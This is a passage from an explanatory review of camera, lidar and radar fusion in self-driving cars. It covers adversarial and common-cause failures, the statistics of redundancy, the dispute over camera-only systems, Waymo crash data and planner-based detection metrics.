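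The effect of misalignment on BEVFusion depends heavily on which sensor moves, because the network relies mainly on lidar. When Yu and colleagues turned each camera by 1 to 5 degrees, its mAP fell only from 67.9% to 67.4%. In a separate study, misaligning the lidar by 2 degrees lowered it from 69.2% to 46.8%. A manufacturer that read only the camera study might conclude that its cars rarely need recalibration.

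Studies also average over different severities and often copy older results instead of rerunning the detectors. Thai and colleagues therefore use published scores only as context and base their claims on tests that run the original and the repaired detector on the same damaged frames. Such paired tests are the most reliable evidence for a remedy, but they cannot be used to rank it against remedies from other studies.

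## What deliberate interference shows about fusion

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model fail, in a way that would not mislead a person. Researchers look for the most harmful change within set limits, whereas fog or dirt does damage at random. With a fusion network, they can alter one sensor's data, leave the other's intact, and see whether the intact data correct the error.

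### Why the worst case differs from the average

A corruption benchmark estimates the average loss over many random changes δ to the sensor data x. A worst-case test looks for the largest loss among all changes up to a size ε:

average = E[ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

worst case = max ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y), for |δ| ≤ ε

Deliberate changes to an image can move a detector's score much further than random changes of the same size. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by +0.001 or −0.001, and every pixel may change by one brightness level. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, so the detector would appear stable in a test with random noise. If every change is chosen to push the score in the same direction, the score moves by 0.001 × 10,000 = 10.

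In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested AVOD, an older camera-lidar detector. When they paired the image from one scene with the lidar data from another, 91% of the boxes matched the lidar scene, so the camera seemed to matter little. Yet deliberate changes to the image alone hid 94% of the vehicles that AVOD had detected. Training on images with ordinary distortions, such as fog and snow, lowered that share only to 92%.

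Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, explain how an altered image can affect a result that rests mainly on lidar. In a simplified fusion layer, each output cᵢ combines camera features aⱼ and lidar features bⱼ:

cᵢ = Σⱼ uᵢⱼ aⱼ + Σⱼ vᵢⱼ bⱼ

If the altered image changes a₁ by Δ, each output changes by uᵢ₁Δ, even though the lidar features stay the same. Later layers may or may not correct this. In tests on five camera-lidar networks, altered images lowered the average score of a target object from 0.727 to 0.151. In two of the networks, changing only the background hid nearby objects.

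### Two older studies of camera and lidar

Two studies from 2022 seem to disagree about whether fusion helps. Their detectors are now out of date, but the reason for the disagreement still matters.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, built camera-only, lidar-only and fusion versions of the same detector, YOLOv4. Fusion was usually more accurate and more robust when they altered one sensor's data. Combining the data at the input worked better than combining features later, mainly when the changes covered the whole image.

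Wang and colleagues then tried adversarial training, which adds altered inputs to the training data. Training against changes to the whole image lowered the input-level network's mAP on clean data from 0.361 to 0.200. It also made the network less robust to altered lidar data, and often to altered images too. The network may have learned to rely more on lidar, but it had also become worse in general. Training on both sensors together helped only slightly. Training against changes only to the areas around cars did less harm, and they consider changes to every pixel an unrealistic threat.

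In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2022) placed a computer-generated object on the roofs of vehicles in recorded scenes. The object appeared in both the camera and the lidar data, but they could design it to disrupt only one. The table shows the share of previously detected vehicles that the detectors missed after the object was added. XENITH is a dataset from North American cities.

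| Detector | Object designed to disrupt | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 32% | 24% |
| Camera and lidar | Nothing (random object) | 6% | 5% |
| Camera and lidar | Lidar | 8% | 10% |
| Camera and lidar | Camera | 26% | 43% |
| Camera and lidar | Both | 33% | 43% |

Adding a camera made the detector much less sensitive to disrupted lidar data, which agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues. But it also made the detector vulnerable to altered images, which cannot affect a detector that uses only lidar. A fusion detector can therefore be more robust than one that uses only the disrupted sensor, but less robust than one that uses only the intact sensor.

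The object also caused ghost detections far away from it. The network attached image features to lidar points that appeared at nearly the same place in the image, even if those points were far from the object that produced the features. For example, a lidar point 60 metres away can appear 3 pixels from the edge of an object 10 metres away. If the object's features spread over those 3 pixels, the network places them 50 metres too far back.

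Adversarial training combined with removing noise from the features reduced misses on XENITH from 43% to 4%, with little loss of accuracy on clean data. The share of tests with a new ghost fell only from 12% to 8%. Tu and colleagues suggest the ghosts are harder to remove because they come partly from wrong matches between pixels and lidar points.

### The October 2026 study of camera and radar

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested five networks on nuScenes recordings. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each part of the image. The researchers altered the front camera's images in eight ways and the radar points in three, always one sensor at a time.

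For the strongest setting of each test, the table shows the share of mAP that the detectors lost and the increase in the distance networks' average error. The camera and radar tests started from different clean scores (0.473 and 0.575 for CRN, for example), so each percentage is relative to the clean score in its own test.

| Change | RADIANT (mAP lost) | CRN (mAP lost) | RC-PDA (added error) | Cam&mmWave (added error) | DORN (added error) |
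|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera** | | | | | |
| Gaussian blur | 25% | 25% | 130% | 417% | 96% |
| Median blur | 25% | 25% | 192% | 398% | 112% |
| Bilateral blur | 21% | 21% | 139% | 185% | 75% |
| Vertical motion blur | 25% | 25% | 175% | 412% | 333% |
| Horizontal motion blur | 25% | 25% | 129% | 347% | 125% |
| Radial motion blur | 25% | 25% | 243% | 384% | 154% |
| Rotational motion blur | 25% | 24% | 191% | 343% | 353% |
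| Lens distortion | 26% | 23% | 111% | 280% | 76% |
| **Radar** | | | | | |
| Distances wrong by 200% | 4% | 8% | 21% | 13% | 17% |
| 70% of points missing | 3% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| 50% extra ghost points | 2% | 7% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Damage to the camera input had the largest effect in all five networks. The weakest vertical motion blur tested was 20 pixels, about three times the blur in the earlier example of a car turning at night. It reduced RADIANT's mAP by 20% and more than tripled Cam&mmWave's error.

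The loss of about a quarter probably understates the damage, because only one of the six cameras was affected. Stronger blur barely lowered the scores further, which suggests that the detectors had already lost most of what they could detect in the front view and that radar did not make up for it.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks use radar. Camera features are dense, while radar points are sparse. The detectors commonly propose objects from the image first, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filters out many radar ghosts, but it also means radar can rarely add a pedestrian the camera has missed. The small losses in the radar tests may therefore mean that radar contributes little to the result, so they don't show that it is a good backup.

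The comparison is limited because blur and missing radar points have no common scale, and the study never removed the radar completely. The networks date from 2021 to 2023, so newer designs may use radar better. The study also applied fixed kinds of blur, distortion and radar error rather than searching for the worst case, so worse inputs may exist. This makes it closer to a corruption benchmark than most work on adversarial examples is, and more relevant to dirt and vibration.

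### Single objects that mislead both sensors

Fusion offers less protection if one object can mislead both sensors. In *Agent-OBJ*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) generated pedestrian-like objects and inserted them into nuScenes scenes, 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car. A camera detector missed them in 68% of trials and a camera-lidar detector in 96%; both detectors missed them in the same trial 64% of the time. For ordinary generated pedestrians, the figures were 5%, 20% and 1%.

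The researchers used only the detectors' outputs, not their internal workings. Without any redesign, the objects also went undetected by BEVFusion in 99% of trials. Replacing one fusion network with another may therefore not remove the weakness.

In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) altered the colours and shape of a computer-generated traffic cone, separately for each network. They then replaced one sensor's view at a time. The table shows the cone's average score.

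| Camera view | Lidar view | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Altered | Original | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Original | Altered | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.18 | 0.02 |

BEVFusion was more sensitive to the altered lidar view, which fits its near-total failure without lidar. DeepInteraction almost stopped detecting the cone when the image was altered, even though the lidar data were intact. This is more surprising because DeepInteraction detects nothing without lidar, so a test with missing sensors would suggest that the camera hardly matters. DeepInteraction seems to need good data from both sensors, so neither serves as a backup for the other. However, the result is for one type of object, and the changes to colour and shape were not equally large.

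*Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) found that recent lidar detectors were as vulnerable to adversarial examples as older ones.

### From altered data to moving cars

Most of these results come from digital tests, in which researchers alter recorded data or insert a simulated object. These tests are repeatable and can isolate one sensor, so they are good evidence about how a network combines its inputs, but they do not show that a real object would have the same effect. The measured effect can also depend heavily on details of the simulation. In *SABER* (2025), an inserted object lowered a camera detector's mAP from 43% to 16%, but only to 23% when the simulation included realistic occlusion.

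In a physical test, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) 3D-printed an object designed to mislead both camera and lidar, then recorded it with real sensors (*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*). According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), such objects evaded all the fusion detectors tested. The effect can therefore persist after printing and under real light and sensor noise. But running a detector on recordings does not show whether a car would crash, because the car in the recording does not react to the detector's output.

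Only a test with a moving car that acts on its own detections includes the tracker, the planner and the brakes. Such a test can show whether an error lasts long enough to matter, although a few runs on a closed track would be weak evidence of what happens on other roads. The 2026 studies by Zhou, Li, Cui and their colleagues did not include one.

### Rare attacks and ordinary failures

The studies would support a manufacturer who argued that attacks on the road are hard to sustain, but they offer no evidence on how often attacks happen. Li and colleagues note that an object designed for one viewpoint often stops working as the car moves. In the tests by Cui and colleagues, a cone designed to mislead BEVFormer, a camera-only network, had an average score of 0.07 at 6.5 metres but 0.60 at 10 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers those 3.5 metres in a quarter of a second.

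The tests also used short distances, from 5 to 15 metres. A car travelling at 48 km/h needs about 26 metres to stop on a dry road, so it must detect an obstacle from much farther away. If the obstacle is hidden only at close range, the car might still stop in time.

How errors spread through a network does not depend on whether someone caused them deliberately. Mud or glare can also change camera features, which enter the same fusion layer.

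The distant ghosts can also appear without an attacker. A lidar scans continuously while a camera captures its image almost instantly, so some lidar points are slightly older or newer than the image. In a car turning at 20 degrees per second, a lag of 25 milliseconds shifts a point by about 9 pixels, three times the gap in the ghost example above. Unless the software corrects for this shift, the network can make the same wrong matches.

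The failure rate under deliberate interference does not carry over to ordinary objects. On XENITH, the object designed to disrupt both sensors hid 43% of vehicles, but a random one hid only 5%. The random object is the better guide to an ordinary roof box or a load of furniture. The share of vehicles missed completely was probably below 5%, because Tu and colleagues also counted a vehicle as missed if the detector's box no longer fitted it closely.

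## How much protection several sensors give

If a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in 1 case in 1,000,000, a thousand times less often than either detector alone.

Now suppose that 5% of each detector's misses have a cause that makes the other detector miss too. Both then miss 0.05 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ of pedestrians, or about one in 20,000. That is fifty times the rate for independent misses, although each detector still misses only one pedestrian in 1,000. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw disables several supposedly separate channels.

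### Why sensors fail together

| Shared cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Weather | Heavy snow weakens both the camera image and the lidar echoes |
| Occlusion | A parked van hides a child from every sensor on the roof |
| Odd objects | An overturned trailer is rare in the training data of every detector |
| Training labels | People labelling the recordings overlooked the same objects for all sensors |
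| Maps | An outdated map leads the software to ignore objects in a new lane |
| Clocks | A timing error shifts the data from all sensors relative to the car's position |
| Power | One failed supply switches off several sensors or the computer they share |
| Software | A bug in shared code delays or discards data from every sensor |

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that fusion software often assumes that sensor faults are independent. This is reasonable when sunlight blinds a camera while radar keeps measuring distances, but not for software faults such as frozen or late frames, which damage the data before fusion, or for calibration faults, which shift positions while each sensor still appears to work normally.

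Changing conditions can link two detectors' errors even if neither detector affects the other. Suppose two detectors each miss 0.1% of vehicles in clear weather and 20% in heavy snow, it snows heavily 2% of the time, and their misses are independent within each kind of weather. Each detector misses about 0.5% of vehicles overall, so an engineer who assumed independence would expect both to miss the same vehicle about 0.0025% of the time. The true rate is about 0.08%, roughly 32 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the snow. Tests in clear weather alone would have given a joint miss rate of 0.0001%.

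The number of sensors is therefore a poor measure of redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions that the sensors cover, because each type provides different information the car needs. For example, four lidars and six radars cannot replace a car's cameras for detecting the colour of a traffic light.

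*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) notes that the benefit of diverse channels also depends on whether simultaneous failures are identical. If a camera detector labels a cyclist a pedestrian and a lidar detector labels the same cyclist a car, the software can at least detect the conflict. Two misses are always identical because both detectors report nothing, so the software has no conflict to detect.

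### How strongly errors correlate

The correlation ρ between two detectors' misses is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If each detector has a miss rate of p, the rate at which both miss the same object is

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p) ≈ p² + ρp

With p = 0.001, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Both detectors miss | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
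| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 0.05 | 1 in 20,000 | 20 times |
| 0.25 | 1 in 4,000 | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 | 1.7 times |

When ρ is much larger than p, the second term dominates, so making both detectors ten times better makes joint misses only ten times rarer, instead of a hundred times.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) measured the correlation between the errors of small networks that classify images. Pairs of networks trained on the same handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate data lowered it to 0.58, while changing the network design or starting values made almost no difference. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, the correlation was about 0.74 with the same training data and 0.65 with separate data.

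In a further test with letters, five networks were each wrong about 9% of the time. All five were wrong on about 4% of the letters, compared with about 6 in a million if their errors had been independent.

Confidence scores would not have exposed many of these shared errors. On the images where the networks were most certain, the correlation between their errors was close to 1, so when one network was wrong, the other almost always was too. Some of those images may have been mislabeled.

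The researchers also trained pairs of networks to make different errors. Strong pressure to differ brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%. Mild pressure worked better, raising the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Giving the networks different input helped more. When five networks each viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation between their errors fell to about 0.25. All five were wrong on about 3% of digits, compared with the roughly 0.1% expected if their errors had been independent.

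These are toy images, and Gottschalk and colleagues say the results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from each other far more than two views of a digit do. The correlation between real sensors' errors could be much lower in ordinary conditions and much higher in snow. Still, the results are good evidence that training detectors separately does not make their errors independent.

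### Braking for either sensor or for both

A car with two detectors can brake when either reports an obstacle or only when both do. The first rule reduces misses but adds false detections, and the second does the reverse. A car with three detectors can also brake when any two agree.

Each detector in the table is assumed to miss 2% of real obstacles and to report a ghost in 1,000 of every million empty scenes. In the columns marked "shared", 5% of misses and 5% of ghosts are assumed to affect all detectors at once.

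| The car brakes for | Misses, independent | Misses, 5% shared | Ghosts per million, independent | Ghosts per million, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 2.00% | 2.00% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 0.04% | 0.14% | 2,000 | 1,950 |
| Both of two | 3.96% | 3.86% | 1 | 51 |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.21% | 3 | 53 |

Requiring two of three detectors to agree reduces both misses and ghosts, which neither the "either" rule nor the "both" rule can do with two detectors. But shared causes of error weaken every rule against the kind of error it prevented best. They more than triple the misses under the "either" rule and multiply the ghosts under the "both" rule by about 50.

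Manufacturers have used both kinds of rule. The Tesla in the Culver City crash braked automatically only if radar and camera agreed. BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which can drive without constant supervision in limited conditions, normally fuses data from all its sensors. It also calculates safety constraints, such as a minimum distance, from individual sensor channels. If the car violates two or more of these constraints, it switches to a safe fallback path, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025).

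Redundancy does not automatically allow a manufacturer to build each channel less carefully. The functional-safety standard ISO 26262 permits a lower integrity level for redundant channels only if each one meets the original safety requirement by itself. Under the framework, the individual channels must therefore keep their original level.

*The Safety Shell* (2023) simulated a fault affecting two channels. Collisions increased in all three two-channel designs when both channels' world models had the fault, although these designs still prevented collisions in some tests. Adding a third channel, even one with limited abilities, clearly helped the car keep driving, but a third channel helps only if it does not share the fault.

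### Overconfidence in position

Correlation also affects the estimated position of an object that both sensors detect. Suppose that each sensor measures the distance to a pedestrian with a variance of 1 m², and that the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of the average is

(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.9 m²

A filter that assumes independent errors leaves out the last term in the bracket and calculates a variance of 0.5 m². This gives a standard error of 0.71 metres, when the true one is 0.95. The filter's calculation implies that the second sensor halves the variance, when it actually reduces it by only a tenth.

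The gap widens as more estimates arrive. With ten such estimates, the calculated variance falls to 0.1 m², but the true variance is still 0.82. This makes the tracker more likely to reject correct measurements.

Position errors can be correlated because both sensors rely on the same estimate of the car's own movement, or because a "smart" sensor sends positions that it has already averaged over time. In the second case, consecutive reports share some measurements, which the filter counts twice.

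Covariance intersection, a method from the 1990s, combines two estimates safely when nobody knows their correlation. For estimates x₁ and x₂ with covariance matrices P₁ and P₂, it calculates

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

The software chooses the weight ω between 0 and 1 to make the resulting uncertainty as small as possible. An ordinary filter gives both estimates full weight, but here the weights add up to 1, so the method never counts the same evidence twice. If P₁ and P₂ do not understate the sensors' errors, P does not understate the error of the result, however correlated those errors are.

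The method's drawback is that it can overstate uncertainty. In the distance example, it reports a variance of 1 m² for every choice of ω, as if the second sensor had added nothing. If the errors were independent, the variance of the average would be 0.5 m². The larger gates that result from overstating the variance also make wrong matches more likely.

The method is more useful when the sensors have different strengths. If a camera has a variance of 0.1 m² sideways and 2 m² in distance, and a radar has the reverse, the fused variance with ω = 0.5 is about 0.19 m² in both directions. Assuming the sensors' errors are independent would give about 0.10 m².

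Covariance intersection does not correct the distance estimates of a camera that places everyone 5 metres too far away while reporting an error of 2 metres. It also has nothing to combine when both sensors miss the object.

### How much testing a safety claim needs

Engineers could avoid assumptions about correlation by testing the whole car. If failures occur at a rate of r per hour, the chance of driving n hours without one is about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so a test needs

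n ≈ 3 / r

failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r. To show fewer than one failure in a billion hours, the cars would have to drive three billion hours without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 / r, and a substantial software change raises doubts about whether the earlier hours still count.

Gottschalk and colleagues applied this to perception software in Germany, where road traffic caused 4.0 deaths per billion kilometres in 2019. That is one death per 250 million kilometres, so showing that the software matches human drivers would take about 750 million kilometres without a death. They also allowed for a higher safety target and for other causes of fatal crashes. In their most favourable case, testers would need 1.5 trillion labelled images, which would cost about €1.2 trillion.

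### Mobileye's case for separate subsystems

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes camera systems for cars, proposed a way to avoid this burden in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They distinguish safety-critical misses, in which the system treats a dangerous situation as harmless, from safety-critical ghosts, in which it treats a harmless situation as dangerous. Validating the complete system without further assumptions would take more than a billion hours of driving, which they compare to recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

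Their alternative is to build several sensing subsystems, test each one separately and combine their results. The argument does not need perfect independence. It needs a limit c on how much more often two subsystems fail together than independence predicts:

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails)

A majority vote among three subsystems fails only if at least two fail together. There are three pairs, so if each subsystem fails with probability p, the vote fails with probability at most 3cp². With p = 10⁻⁵ per hour and c = 1, that is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is below one in a billion. By the rule above, testers would need only 300,000 failure-free hours for each subsystem.

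The whole saving depends on c being small. For rare failures with correlation ρ, c is about 1 + ρ/p. A correlation of just 0.01 makes c about 1,000 and raises the limit on the failure rate to 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 300 times the target. Meeting the target would require a correlation below about 0.00002.

Testing the subsystems separately would not reveal this problem. With ρ = 0.01, a given pair of subsystems would fail together about once in 10 million hours, so testers would most likely see no joint failure in 300,000 hours. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system.

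They also calculated that, in the most favourable case, redundancy would reduce the 1.5 trillion images to 52 million with two independent subsystems and to 1.5 million with three. With two subsystems and a correlation of 0.01, the number would be 37 billion. The method also cannot be used for a single network that fuses all sensors, because such a network has no separate subsystems to test.

The argument for separate subsystems is stronger when different sensors make different kinds of error. In snow, a camera may miss a car while a lidar reports a ghost. The method counts misses and ghosts separately, so this does not count as a joint failure. Separate subsystems also make each sensor's weaknesses easier to find. But the billion-hour figure depends on an assumption about correlation that the tests cannot confirm, so it isn't a demonstrated failure rate.

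### The dispute over cameras alone

Tesla has instead removed sensors. In 2021 it announced that it would drop radar from its US-built Model 3 and Model Y cars, as IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reports. In 2022 it began to remove ultrasonic sensors too. According to a notice quoted by Electrek (2022), a camera-based network that maps occupied space would replace them, offering longer range and distinguishing objects better, though some features were limited at first.

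Tesla turned off its radars to make its cars safer, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in an August 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025). He claimed that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention." If they disagree with the cameras, he asked, "which one wins?" He said this ambiguity increases risk.

Musk was replying to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who had asked why Tesla would not add a $500 lidar to reach superhuman safety. All of Uber's partners combine cameras, radar and lidar, and Khosrowshahi said, "I personally think that's the right solution, but I could be proven wrong" (Teslarati quotes both). Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, went further in August 2026, saying that camera-only systems can't support fully autonomous driving (TechRadar, *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*).

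Musk's concern has some support. In the tests by Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, most fusion networks did worse with very dark images than with no cameras, so bad data from one sensor can make detection worse than using a good sensor alone. A car with only cameras also avoids misalignment between cameras and lidar.

But in those tests the camera was the bad sensor. The answer to "which one wins" can also depend on conditions, because fusion can weight each sensor by how reliable it is at the time, as the log-odds rule does when its inputs are well calibrated. Removing lidar and radar ends the disagreement, but the camera can still be wrong. If it misses a pedestrian in the dark, a car without other sensors may have no sign of the error.

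Several cameras with overlapping views provide some redundancy, for instance when mud covers one lens. They provide much less at night or in fog, which affect all the cameras.

In October 2026, Musk said that Tesla's robotaxi service is limited at night because pets are hard to see. Lambert (2026) argues in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that lidar and radar would solve this. Lidar would help, but small animals return few points. The 64-beam lidar described earlier would put about 11 points on a cat-sized animal at 20 metres and about 3 at 40 metres. A denser lidar would put more points on the animal.

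The remaining arguments for cameras concern data, simplicity and cost. Tesla can collect training data from its customers' cars, which also carry cameras, and it has fewer types of sensor to align, clean and maintain. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* explains that if Tesla's approach works, its purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, will cost a fraction of what a Waymo car costs, and robotaxis could spread much faster. That could also improve safety, because a fleet that halves the crash rate and drives four times as far prevents more crashes than one that cuts the rate by 80%. This safety argument only works if camera-only cars are already safer than the drivers they replace. A $500 lidar would also weaken the cost advantage.

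### What crash statistics show

Waymo has published the largest set of results. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. They had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the roughly 93 expected of human drivers.

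The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, made an independent comparison. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the crash reports and kept only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. The last column of the table shows the difference from human drivers in such crashes.

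| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | IIHS: police-reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not studied |

The two comparisons agree on the overall direction, and IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes. Their results for individual cities differ, most in San Francisco and Austin. The comparisons cover different years and kinds of crash, Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where in a city its cars drive, and IIHS had a small sample in Austin.

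Waymo acknowledges several limits. The benchmark includes all human drivers, so drunk and distracted people raise its crash rate. It does not adjust for the time of day, and it excludes motorways. The cities get little or no snow. The distance of 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) is also too short for a firm conclusion about deaths, since it is well below the 750 million kilometres calculated above for Germany. It is more than enough for injury crashes, which are far more common.

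Tesla has much less evidence. In July 2026 the company reported over 380,000 miles of unsupervised robotaxi driving with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the 3/r rule, no incidents in 380,000 miles shows only that the rate is probably below 7.9 per million miles, about twice Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes. Average human drivers would have had a 24% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

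The Cybercab then had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened during driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, while the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver on board. These crashes don't give a crash rate either, because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS.

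### Why fleet records cannot isolate the sensors

Even complete records from Waymo and Tesla would not show how much lidar and radar contribute to safety, because the companies also differ in their maps, software, computers, service areas and speeds. Any of these could account for part of a difference in crash rates.

The choice of roads alone can change the crash rate. In Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 2.7 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. For Tesla's supervised system, the share of miles driven off motorways rose from 36% to 42% in about a year, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. If crashes were three times as common per mile on those roads as on motorways, this shift would raise the overall rate by 7% without any change in the car. A human supervisor also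 prevents some crashes, so crash rates from supervised miles are a poor measure of how often the sensors or software fail.

Many crashes have little to do with detection. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS figures, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. Good detection probably helps a car avoid rear-ending others, but so do steady attention and a longer following distance. How often a car is rear-ended depends heavily on the driver behind it.

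Waymo's record shows that a car can combine cameras, lidar and radar and still crash far less often than people do. This is strong evidence against the claim that sensor disagreement makes such cars unsafe. The record does not rule out a camera-only car doing equally well, and it contains little evidence about snow, when cameras and lidar are especially likely to fail together.

A better test would retrain the same software with and without each sensor, run each version on the same recorded drives, and count the dangerous misses and false detections. Waymo and other companies that use lidar have the recordings to do this. Simulations could then estimate which of those errors would have led to a crash.

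## How a wrong world model leads to wrong driving

A detection error does harm only if it changes how the car moves. The prediction and planning software works from the world model, so a small error in that model can cause a crash, while a large one may have no effect. The car can also drive badly when the world model is right, as some of Waymo's recalls show.

### How a planner uses the world model

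The prediction software gives each tracked object one or more possible paths over the next few seconds, each with a probability. The planner then generates many candidate trajectories for the car and calculates a cost for each. In simplified form, the cost of a trajectory τ is

C(τ) = Σᵢ pᵢ(τ) Kᵢ + D(τ)

Here pᵢ(τ) is the probability that the car hits object i, Kᵢ is the cost of that collision, and D(τ) covers everything else, such as harsh braking, lost time and broken traffic rules. The car follows the trajectory with the lowest cost. Real planners have more terms and some fixed limits.

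Suppose that a planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 to hitting a pedestrian and 10 to braking hard, and that braking would prevent the collision. The planner then brakes whenever the estimated probability of a collision is above 1%. The car still brakes if a detection error lowers that estimate from 95% to 60%, but it drives on if an error lowers the estimate from 2% to 0.5%.

The direction of an error matters as well as its size. For example, a tracker might estimate that a pedestrian standing still on the pavement, 1 metre from the car's lane, is moving towards it at 0.5 metres per second. The predicted position after three seconds would then be half a metre inside the lane, and the car may brake unnecessarily. The same error in their speed along the pavement would hardly matter, because the predicted position would stay outside the lane.

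### What a half-second delay does

At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds covers 7.5 metres before it brakes. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², it needs another 15² / (2 × 7.5) = 15 metres to stop, for a total of 22.5 metres. If the detector reports a pedestrian half a second late, the car travels another 7.5 metres before it brakes and needs 30 metres in all. The table shows the result for a pedestrian who steps into the lane at different distances and stays there.

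| Distance to the pedestrian | Detected at once | Detected 0.5 s late |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | Hit at 38 km/h | Hit at 54 km/h |
| 20 m | Hit at 22 km/h | Hit at 44 km/h |
| 25 m | Stops 2.5 m short | Hit at 31 km/h |
| 40 m | Stops 17.5 m short | Stops 10 m short |

At 40 metres the delay does no harm, but at 25 metres it turns a safe stop into a collision at 31 km/h. On a wet road with half the deceleration, the car would need 37.5 metres to stop without the delay and 45 metres with it, so the same delay becomes dangerous at longer distances.

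### Planner-based metrics

Average precision would count all the late detections in the table equally. The planner-based metric that nuScenes uses, planning KL-divergence (PKL), instead measures how far the detector's errors change a planner's decisions. The planner is a neural network that gives a probability for each position x the car might occupy at each future time t:

PKL = Σₜ Σₓ p(xₜ | labels) ln [p(xₜ | labels) / p(xₜ | detections)]

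Suppose the planner considers only one future moment, by which the car has either stopped or driven on. Given the labels, which include a pedestrian ahead, the planner assigns a 90% probability to stopping. Given the output of a detector that missed the pedestrian, it assigns 5%. The PKL is 0.9 ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.10/0.95), or about 2.4. If the detector instead misses only a parked car far behind, the planner assigns the same probabilities as it does with the labels, so the PKL is zero.

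The PKL score depends on the planner. If the planner barely responds to cyclists, the penalty for missing them is low. PKL also measures only how much detection errors change the planner's decisions, so it can penalize an error that makes the car too cautious as heavily as one that makes it reckless.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* tested how well detection metrics predict driving performance by running 16 detectors in a complete driving system in a simulator. The nuScenes detection score was a better predictor than average precision, and the study advised against relying on planner-based metrics alone. Planner-based metrics are more useful for finding the frames in which an error mattered than for ranking detectors.

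### Perception error models

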